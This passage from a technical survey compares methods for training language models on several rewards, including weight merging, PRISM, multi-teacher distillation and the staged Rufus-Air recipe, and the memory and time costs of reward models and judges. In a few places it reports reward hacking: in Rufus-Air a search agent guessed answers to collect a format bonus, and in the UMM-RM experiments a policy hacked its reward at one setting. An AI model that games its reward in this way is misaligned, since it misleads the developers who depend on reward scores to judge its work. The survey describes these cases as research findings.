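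1. Start one copy of the model for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward for m steps.
3. Average the copies' weights and give the result to every copy.
4. Repeat until training ends, then merge once more.

If m equals the whole length of training, the method is the same as rewarded soups. If m is 1, each copy takes a single step from the same point before the merge, and with plain gradient descent, averaging those steps gives the same update as training on a weighted sum of the rewards. Intermediate values let the copies specialise for a while without drifting far apart.

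Ghari and colleagues prove a limit on how far the merged policy can fall short of the best one. The limit tightens with more training, but part of it grows with (m − 1)², which is 9 when m is 4 and 1,521 when m is 40. They assume that every loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is not true of language models. They recommend choosing m by testing on held-out data.

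The experiments covered small molecules, DNA sequences and summaries of Reddit posts, with three rewards each. Only the summarization experiment used a general language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives average scores, which are not comparable between columns. For molecules and DNA, the averages include only outputs that no other output from the same model beat on all three rewards.

| Method | Molecules | DNA | Summaries |
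|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards combined into one | 1.291 | 0.567 | 0.453 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.306 | 0.567 | 0.473 |
| IterativeRS | 1.402 | 0.593 | 0.485 |
| Supervised training on labelled rewards | 0.677 | 0.584 | 0.452 |

IterativeRS came first on all three tasks, though only by small margins for DNA and summaries. It was also meant to balance the rewards, but its molecules had the least even scores of the four methods. For the summaries, the team tried seven sets of merging weights for both merging methods and kept the set that the reward models scored highest. Training on the combined reward offered no such choice. Three of the four measures in the summary score are the reward models themselves, and the fourth is ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so the experiment would detect little of any reward hacking that occurred.

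### Separate policies inside one model

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the policies separate even after training and combine their predictions for each token. Their method, PRISM, has one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce bad answers. All of them are the same language model with a different learned prefix, a short series of trained vectors added to the prompt. Each round of training goes as follows:

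1. For every token, run the model once with each prefix. Each run produces a logit, an unnormalised score, for every possible next token.
2. Add the positive policies' logits with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, subtract γ times the negative policy's logits, and pick the next token from the result. The αs minus γ must equal 1.
3. Score the finished answers on every reward and compute a separate group-relative advantage for each.
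4. Update each positive policy on its own reward, changing both its prefix and the shared weights.
5. Update the negative policy on answers that fail by any standard, changing only its prefix.

With three rewards, the weights might be 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ might be 0.05. If a token's logits are 2, 1 and 0 under the positive policies and 3 under the negative policy, its combined logit is 1.10 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.15 = 1.20.

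For the negative policy, PRISM passes each of an answer's advantages through the sigmoid function and takes the geometric mean of the results. A low mean marks a bad answer. An answer with mixed advantages of +2 and −2 scores lower (0.32) than an average answer with two advantages of 0 (0.50). GDPO adds the advantages, so it would give both answers 0.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on science questions with one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. The next table gives percentages for GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

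| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GDPO | PRISM | Right format: GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.68 | 28.35 | 33.04 | 26.34 | 81.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.23 | 29.01 | 29.24 | 76.56 | 87.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.93 | 29.91 | 31.92 | 85.94 | 88.17 |

PRISM beat GDPO on both measures with all three models, but most of its advantage was in format. The headline lead of 17.8 points for the DeepSeek model is in a score that averages format, accuracy, and the share of answers that are right on both, across two tests. Training with either method made Qwen2.5 3B less accurate on GPQA. The reported lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B seems to be a mistake. PRISM's GPQA average is printed as 58.45, but the three figures it should summarise average 47.62. Correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

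PRISM and GDPO scored nearly the same on a test of calling software tools. PRISM scored slightly higher on format (95.2% against 93.8%) and on one measure of accuracy (53.5% against 52.1%), and slightly lower on another (36.2% against 36.4%). Without the negative policy, PRISM's two accuracy figures fell to 52.8% and 34.8%. PRISM also scored higher than GDPO for helpfulness and harmlessness on three sets of prompts, by 0.03 to 0.22 points.

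Despite these results, rewards can still compete in PRISM. The positive policies have separate prefixes but update the same shared weights, where their gradients can conflict. A more distinctive benefit is that a developer can change the αs after training. When Liang and colleagues raised the α for correctness, format or length in turn, the policy scored highest on the quality with the largest α. However, each token requires one calculation per policy, or four for three rewards.

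### Distilling specialists into one model

Multi-teacher distillation combines separately trained policies into an ordinary single model. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from all the domains.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train it by reinforcement learning with the reward that suits that domain. These specialists become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
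3. Take another copy of the fine-tuned model as the student and have it answer prompts from all the domains.
4. Send each answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own, but computes how probable it would have found each token of the student's.
5. Update the student towards the teacher's probabilities.

In the simplest form of the last step, each token has the advantage

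log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is +1.39, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 2%, the advantage is −1.61, and the update makes the token less likely. A verifier scores the answer as a whole, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. Because the student writes the answers, it also learns how to continue after its own mistakes, which a teacher's stored answers would rarely contain.

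This arrangement never combines the rewards, so they don't need a common scale. The maths specialist can train on a verifier and the chat specialist on a learned reward model. The student isn't trained on either reward, but it learns to imitate the specialists, so if one of them has learned to exploit its reward model, the student will probably do the same.

Ma and colleagues compared distillation with other ways to build one model, all starting from the same fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The maths column averages two years of the AIME competition, and the instructions column averages two tests of precise instruction-following. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems to fix. The last column shows the share of the specialists' improvement that each method achieved, averaged over the three domains.

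| Method | Maths | Instructions | SWE-bench Verified | Share of specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist for each domain | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| All domains mixed | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| One domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Imitating the specialists' stored answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
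| Task arithmetic | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

Distillation had the highest overall share and came within about a point of the specialists in every domain. Its lead over mixed training looks smaller in the original units, at 0.2 points in maths, 1.1 in instructions and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified, or eight problems out of 500. Training on one domain after another did worst in maths, the second of its three stages, and maths accuracy fell while the model was learning software engineering.

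Simple averaging, the method behind rewarded soups, kept only a third of the improvement. One likely reason is that averaging three specialists keeps only a third of the change each one made to the starting weights. Task arithmetic avoids this by adding the changes, and it came close to mixed training without further training of the merged model.

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters. After distillation it matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests, including competition maths and programming, and trailed them by 2.2 points on instruction-following and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that the method works at that size, but Ma and colleagues compared the large model only with its teachers and its starting point, so the results don't show whether the method is better than mixed training.

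### When one teacher dominates

A later study, by a different group from the one that developed optimistic updates, was less favourable. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in maths, programming and instruction-following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, then distilled them into students in the same way. The table gives average accuracy on six tests.

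| Method | 9B | 4B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Distillation from the best single teacher | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Multi-teacher distillation with rescaled feedback | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Imitating the specialists' stored answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

A student with three teachers did no better than a student with only the best one, and it learned almost nothing from the maths teacher. The cause was a new form of the imbalance that Wu and colleagues had found in ordinary training. The instruction-following teacher's log-probabilities differed from the student's much more than the other teachers' did. In the first batch, the spread of these differences was 2.3 to 4.4 times that of all domains combined for the instruction-following teacher, and about half that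 of all domains combined for the maths teacher. For the 4-billion-parameter student, instruction-following supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start of training.

Li and colleagues correct this by multiplying each domain's advantages by

spread over all domains / spread in this domain

and keeping the multiplier between 0.25 and 4. If maths feedback is half as spread out as the whole batch, its multiplier is 2. Instruction-following usually stayed at the minimum of 0.25. Rescaling improved the average by 1.2 to 2.4 points, and the improvement held in three repeat runs at each size. Most of it came from turning instruction-following down, not from turning maths up. For the two larger models, fixed weights of 2 for maths, 1 for programming and 0.25 for instruction-following worked about as well, so a developer may only need to measure the imbalance once.

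Even with this correction, distillation trailed both task arithmetic and imitation of stored answers, which Ma and colleagues had ranked below it. The comparison with imitation is not quite fair, because the teachers' stored answers could run to about 16,000 tokens, while the distilled students trained on answers of at most 8,192. That objection doesn't apply to task arithmetic, which involves no further training. The two studies also differ in their models and in how much the specialists could teach. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, Ma's specialist gained 36 points over its starting model, while Li's largest specialist gained 8.

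A developer can also combine merging with distillation. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) proposes merging the specialists by task arithmetic to give the student a better start, then distilling from them. The method gives more weight to domains where a verifier shows that the student is still well behind its teacher.

### What published recipes do

Separate reward sources predate these methods. DeepMind trained its 2022 chatbot, Sparrow, against a preference reward model and a second model that estimated whether an answer broke one of Sparrow's rules. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Both projects still trained a single policy on the combined rewards. Developers in 2026 use more sources, including verifiers and language-model judges, and arrange the training in several ways.

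*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes mixed training, in which each stage combines reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests in proportions that the developers adjust from stage to stage. The developers say they chose this because training on one domain after another loses some of the earlier gains. Ma's comparison supports this claim, since mixed training kept 88% of the specialists' gain and sequential training kept 78%.

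NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) mostly trains on tasks in sequence, but one stage mixes about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. The developers combined these tasks because doing so did not lower scores on any test, and because the answers take similar amounts of time to generate and check. The rise in scores shows that mixing the tasks was safe, but not that it worked better than three separate stages would have.

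Distillation from specialists is the most common choice among the recipes described here. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Motif's developers switched off the verifiers' rewards during distillation, so an answer's correctness affected the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

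The KAT-Coder developers say that merging weights can improve some skills at the expense of others, and the DeepSeek developers say that both merging and mixed training often lower performance. Plain averaging's poor results support both claims about merging, but task arithmetic did much better in both controlled studies and beat distillation in one. Of these distilled models, only MiMo-V2-Flash is supported by a published comparison of distillation with mixed, sequential and merged training from the same starting model, and that comparison used a model a tenth of its size.

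### Rufus-Air's eight stages

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, gives the most detailed account of a sequential recipe. It describes training an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, each starting from the result of the one before. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, and the other seven were reinforcement learning. The table lists those seven stages and one gain from each.

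| Stage | Source of the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check the answer | 5.3 on GPQA |
| Coding | Unit tests | 7.3 on LiveCodeBench |
| Instruction-following | Programs and a language-model judge | 24.7 on Multi-challenge |
| General tool use | Program that checks the final state of a database | 9.8 on Tau2-Retail |
| Coding agent | Tests run after the agent finishes | 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified |
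| Web search | Language-model judge with the known answer | 3.0 on BrowseComp |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | 6.0 on Arena-Hard v2 hard prompts |

Chang and colleagues trained on the rewards that are hardest to exploit first and the learned reward model last, so that the policy would spend less time training against a reward it could hack. The exception is the instruction-following stage, which uses a language-model judge but comes early because the model could already follow instructions fairly well and the team saw little opportunity for reward hacking.

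Two rewards had unintended effects. The search agent at first earned a bonus for a correctly formatted final answer, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. In the instruction-following stage, an answer earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. When the team added optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the answers became long and repetitive. Policies in the medical rubric experiments also wrote longer answers to satisfy more criteria.

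Little of the evidence concerns the order itself. The team found that instruction-following improved more when the reasoning stage came first, but did not compare the whole sequence with mixed training or distillation. It says that its order worked, but not that the order was shown to be optimal. Some gains were lost in later stages. The coding agent stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the final model scored 65.6% again. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 73.5% after the reasoning stage to 67.9% after the coding stage. Two measurements of the next model gave 71.1% and 73.4%, so part of that drop may be noise.

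One ablation tested GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can amplify noise in small score gaps. The team ran the search stage, where the judge's scores were noisy, with and without the division and changed nothing else. The pass rate on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

The last stage used Skywork's ready-made reward model, and the choice of prompts mattered a good deal. Training on all the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, noticeably degraded coding and instruction-following. The team then removed every prompt whose stored answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken, reducing the set from 112,052 prompts to 75,815. With HelpSteer3, a more varied collection, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. Prompts with complex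 instructions or agent tasks were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not score them reliably.

With the filtered prompts, the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on instruction-following and competition maths changed by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues give no comparable before-and-after figure for coding, the skill that the unfiltered prompts had damaged most visibly.

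The reward in this stage penalized long answers only when the reward model's score was above zero. Bradley-Terry training does not fix where zero lies, so the penalty could apply to a long answer on one prompt but not to an equally long and equally good answer on another. This reward model gave the preferred answers in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23, so at least some long answers probably went unpenalized.

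## What several reward models and judges cost

Extra reward models and judges tend to add more to memory use than to training time. Generating the policy's answers takes up most of each training step, and in one set of measurements scoring took only 5% to 13% of the step. But any model that might have to score an answer usually stays loaded on a GPU throughout. Developers can save memory by getting several judgments from one model, though those judgments then share more of their errors.

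### Memory

A model that only scores answers usually needs two bytes of memory per parameter for its weights. In Meta's CGPO experiment, the helpfulness reward model and the factuality judge had 70 billion parameters each. The safety reward model, the safety judge and the refusal judge had 8 billion each. Together they need

(2 × 70 + 3 × 8) billion × 2 bytes = 328 GB

This requires at least five 80 GB GPUs, not counting the memory the models need to process their input text. The engagement reward model would add 16 GB or 140 GB, depending on which of the two sizes given for Meta's engagement predictor applies to it.

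The policy needs far more memory. Its frozen starting copy takes 140 GB, but the policy is being trained, so the GPUs must also hold a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, the policy takes 1,120 GB. The five scoring models then account for about a fifth of the total.

By the same estimate, a value model as large as the policy would need another 1,120 GB. CGPO could use less memory than PPO, even with its judges, because it doesn't train a value model. Xu and colleagues call CGPO cost-efficient and say it is as efficient as the conventional pipeline, but they report no GPU-hours or running times for their experiments.

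### Calls per answer

Memory depends on how many models the system contains, while computation depends on how many of them score each answer.

| Arrangement | Model calls per answer |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of N reward models | N |
| Router choosing among N reward models | 1, plus a small cost for the choice |
| CGPO | 1 reward model, plus each learned judge for the task |
| Rubric with C criteria | From 1 to C, depending on whether the judge marks them together |
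| Program | 0 |

The computation CGPO needs to score an answer therefore varies between tasks. Leaving aside the unexplained style judge, an answer to a trivia question goes to the helpfulness model, the factuality judge and the refusal judge, which have 148 billion parameters in total. An answer to a dangerous request goes to the safety reward model and the safety judge, which have 16 billion in total. If the two answers are equally long, scoring the first takes about nine times as much computation.

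Routing reduces the number of calls to reward models but not the memory they need. In Wu and Lu's speed test, eight reward models took up seven of the eight GPUs, leaving one to train the policy. Their router was faster than a majority vote of all eight models and faster than sending every pair to the slowest, a judge with 32 billion parameters, but slower than using only the fastest, which had 0.6 billion.

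A judge that reasons before its verdict takes much longer to run than a conventional reward model. The reward model processes all the tokens of an answer together in one pass, but the judge has to generate its reasoning one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each. In the experiment that trained judges to imitate a stronger one, the judge with the best results wrote 982 tokens on average, which can be longer than the answer it is judging.

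With a hard gate, developers can run the check that uses the least compute first and skip the remaining calls for answers that fail it. If a program rejects half of the maths answers, CRPG needs half as many calls to the reward model. In chat, where the refusal judge might reject one answer in ten, this would save only a tenth of the calls to the larger models.

### Time spent on scoring

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest timings. The team used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eight answers to each of 128 prompts per step.

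| Task | How the system scored answers | Writing answers | Scoring | Updating the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Rules | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | Running the program | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| General requests | Judge with 7 billion parameters | 71% | 7% | 22% |

A check that needs no model can still be slow, for example when a program gets stuck in an endless loop and its test runs until the time limit. Running code took up a larger share of its task's step than the language-model judge did of its own, although the steps for the two tasks may have differed in length.

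Scoring takes a smaller share of training time when answers are long. According to *History Rhymes* (2025), generating answers of up to 16,000 tokens took 84% of training time for a code model and 91% for a maths model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95%, which left less than 5% for scoring and updating the model together. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects estimates of generation's share that range from about 70% to over 90%. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) says conventional reward models take negligible time because they process text without generating any.

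Scoring time is more noticeable when answers are shorter and models are larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks down the time per training step for a policy with 70 billion parameters generating 512-token answers on 64 GPUs. Scoring takes 5 to 8 seconds of a step that lasts 50 to 75, or about a tenth. Computing the starting model's probabilities takes another 4 to 6 seconds. A second reward model of similar size would presumably add about 5 to 8 seconds more if it ran after the first.

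Judges can also run at the same time, so that scoring takes only as long as the slowest judge. If a refusal judge takes 1 second, a factuality judge 4 seconds and a set of unit tests 10 seconds, they take 15 seconds in turn but 10 seconds together. Saving this time requires more hardware. Four judges like the one in the table, run in turn, would take 28 units of time instead of 7 and make the step 21% longer. Running all four at once would avoid the delay but would need four times as many GPUs for judging.

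Another way to save time is to score each answer as soon as the policy finishes it. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had 16,000, so the system could score most of a batch while the policy was still writing the rest. They combined this with adjustable time limits for code and with judges that share GPUs with other work. Together, these changes made training a further 23.9% faster on average. That is more than scoring's original share of each step, presumably because they had already sped up generation, which made scoring's share larger.

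These percentages do not include the time that GPUs reserved for a judge spend idle. A judge that accounts for 7% of the step time could keep its GPU reserved for the other 93% as well, so a developer who compares only running times will underestimate how much GPU time the judge ties up.

### Building, checking and tuning

Much of the work comes before or after the policy's training run. A program that checks maths answers needs a known result for each problem, and a coding judge needs unit tests for each exercise. A learned judge needs labelled examples and its own training run. When the policy learns to get round a judge, someone has to spot this by reading the policy's answers, then rewrite the judge's prompt or retrain the judge.

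Evaluating the policy also costs money. Xu and colleagues considered it costly to run AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard repeatedly during training, so they measured helpfulness with a reward model in their warm-up ablation. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which concerns training with rubrics, includes a test with up to 2,048 answers per prompt. With 500 prompts, such a test means grading about a million answers. To limit the cost, the paper used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader, with reasoning switched off.

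Tuning may be the largest use of extra compute, and it is the hardest to see. Trying five values for one reward weight takes five training runs, which adds far more compute than a judge that makes each step a tenth longer. CGPO's five tasks have 20 numbers to set, and testing two values of each in every combination would take more than a million runs. In practice, developers choose most of these numbers by judgment or copy them from earlier work. A method that removes one sensitive setting could therefore save enough compute to run several extra judges, but published comparisons rarely count trial runs.

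### Several scores from one model

The weights of five separate reward models with 8 billion parameters each take up 80 GB in total. Three common methods provide some of the benefit of several models with little more than the 16 GB needed for one.

The way to get several reward scores with the least compute is to give one network several scoring layers, called heads. Each head turns the same internal representation into its own score. In Llama 3 8B that representation has 4,096 numbers, so a head needs only about 4,096 weights, and a single pass produces all the scores. But if the representation doesn't encode an error in the answer, no head can detect it.

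Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ more. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the network's matrices:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so the addition holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Making such an addition to each of two matrices in every layer of Llama 3 8B, as Wu and Lu did when they trained their policy, adds about 6.8 million parameters per member.

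The third method is weight averaging. *WARM*, a 2024 paper, proposes training several reward models from the same starting point and averaging their weights, which leaves one ordinary reward model. Averaging weights differs from averaging scores, and it works only if the models are similar enough. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging the weights of those two networks gives 0 and 0, so the resulting network always returns 0.

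| Five members built on an 8-billion-parameter model | Parameters to store | Passes per answer | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 40 billion | 5 | Yes |
| One model with five heads | 8 billion + 20,000 | 1 | Yes |
| One model with five LoRA additions | 8 billion + 34 million | 5 | Yes |
| Average of five models' weights | 8 billion | 1 | No |

LoRA saves memory but little computation, because each adapter changes the calculation inside the network, so the answer has to be run through the network once per ensemble member. Fu and Xue cite a 2024 comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected better against reward hacking than ensembles of heads. This is consistent with LoRA changing the network's internal representation, which separate heads leave unchanged.

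With all three methods, the members still share the errors of one pretrained network. Averaging the weights also leaves a developer with one score instead of five, so the developer can no longer use disagreement between the scores as a warning sign.

Meta's helpfulness reward model and factuality judge both came from Llama 3 70B, and its three smaller models came from versions of Llama 3 8B. If LoRA adapters on one shared copy of each base model had worked as well, the weights would have needed about 156 GB of memory instead of 328 GB. But the helpfulness model and the factuality judge would then probably have made more of the same mistakes, which matters because the judge was there to catch answers that the helpfulness model overrated.

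### Merging experts into one reward model

Fu and Xue try to keep some of the variety of an ensemble while building a single model. Their method, UMM-RM, has four steps:

1. Start from a fine-tuned language model and copy its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to make eight experts.
2. Keep one expert active for every token, with a weight of 0.75, and let a gate choose two, four or six of the other seven to share the remaining 0.25.
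3. Train this larger network on preference data, so that the experts drift apart.
4. Average the experts' weights to get back a network of the original size. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets the others.

If calibration changed nothing, each of the other seven experts would contribute about 3.6% of the final weights. The times in the table are for a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters scoring 32 answers at once on the same GPU.

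| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 hours | 382 ms |
| Experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| UMM-RM | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

The merged model takes twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model, but it scores answers as fast as an ordinary one and about four times as fast as the ensemble. Its quality was close to the ensemble's. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting policies, the one trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained on the ensemble's mean in 22.0% of cases, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version won 11.8% of its comparisons with the same ensemble-trained policy and lost 17.1%. Both policies did better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. During PPO training, the four- and six-expert versions also generally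 reached higher true scores than *WARM* with three averaged models.

UMM-RM adds a setting to tune, the weight on the shared expert, and the results depended on it. The policy hacked the reward at a weight of 0.1, and at 0.9 its final true score was lower than at any of the other three weights tested. The largest reward model Fu and Xue built this way had 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether merging would work as well at the sizes Meta used.

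### One judge that imitates a panel

A developer can also run a panel of large judges once and train a small model to copy it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, did this at Amazon with a panel of models that had 260 billion parameters in total. Three judges assessed each pair of answers separately. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their votes. If they still disagreed, a final judge decided. The team ran this on 20,000 pairs with human labels and kept the roughly 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label.

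A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters then learned to write out the entire discussion, playing all the judges itself. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for a correct verdict, useful discussion, efficiency and format. During training, the weight on each reward rose when the average reward was below its target and fell when it was above. For example, a weight of 5 on correctness, with a target of 0.95 and an average reward of 0.75, would rise to 5.35 at the next adjustment. Adjusting the weights improved accuracy on RewardBench from 89.7% with fixed weights to 91.3%, though the developers had to choose four targets as well as the starting weights.

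The next table compares the small judge with the panel method and Think-J, which reasons as a single judge. PPE is a multilingual set of human preferences.

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench | PPE | Time for 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 260 billion | 94.5% | 46.3% | 2.9 minutes |
| JudgePanel | 14 billion | 91.3% | 45.6% | 1.5 minutes |
| Think-J | 32 billion | 90.5% | 40.2% | 1.0 minute |

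JudgePanel's weights need about 28 GB, compared with 520 GB for the panel's, but it is only about twice as fast because it has to write the whole discussion. On RewardBench it makes about 60% more errors than the panel. Training took 24 hours on eight GPUs, not counting the panel's work on the 20,000 pairs. Adapting the judge to a new domain took about five minutes and 200 to 500 labelled examples, so it would take little work to maintain.

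Three judges played by one model are probably not as independent as three separate models. When a simulated judge changed its vote on RewardBench, the final verdict was right 91.0% of the time. Qian and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from random changes, but it is also almost exactly the model's overall accuracy. The discussion could still be helping, since the pairs that cause disagreement may be harder than average, but the figure alone doesn't show that. A comparison of training data gives stronger evidence that discussion helps. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on the discussions scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, while one trained on majority votes without discussion scored 78.6%.

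The team tested JudgePanel on fixed benchmarks and did not use it to train a policy, so nobody knows how easily a policy could exploit it. Training with it would also be slow. At the measured rate, comparing each of the 1,024 answers in one *RollPacker* step with a baseline would take about 15 minutes. More GPUs or larger batches would shorten this, but a conventional reward model needs only seconds for a batch of short answers.
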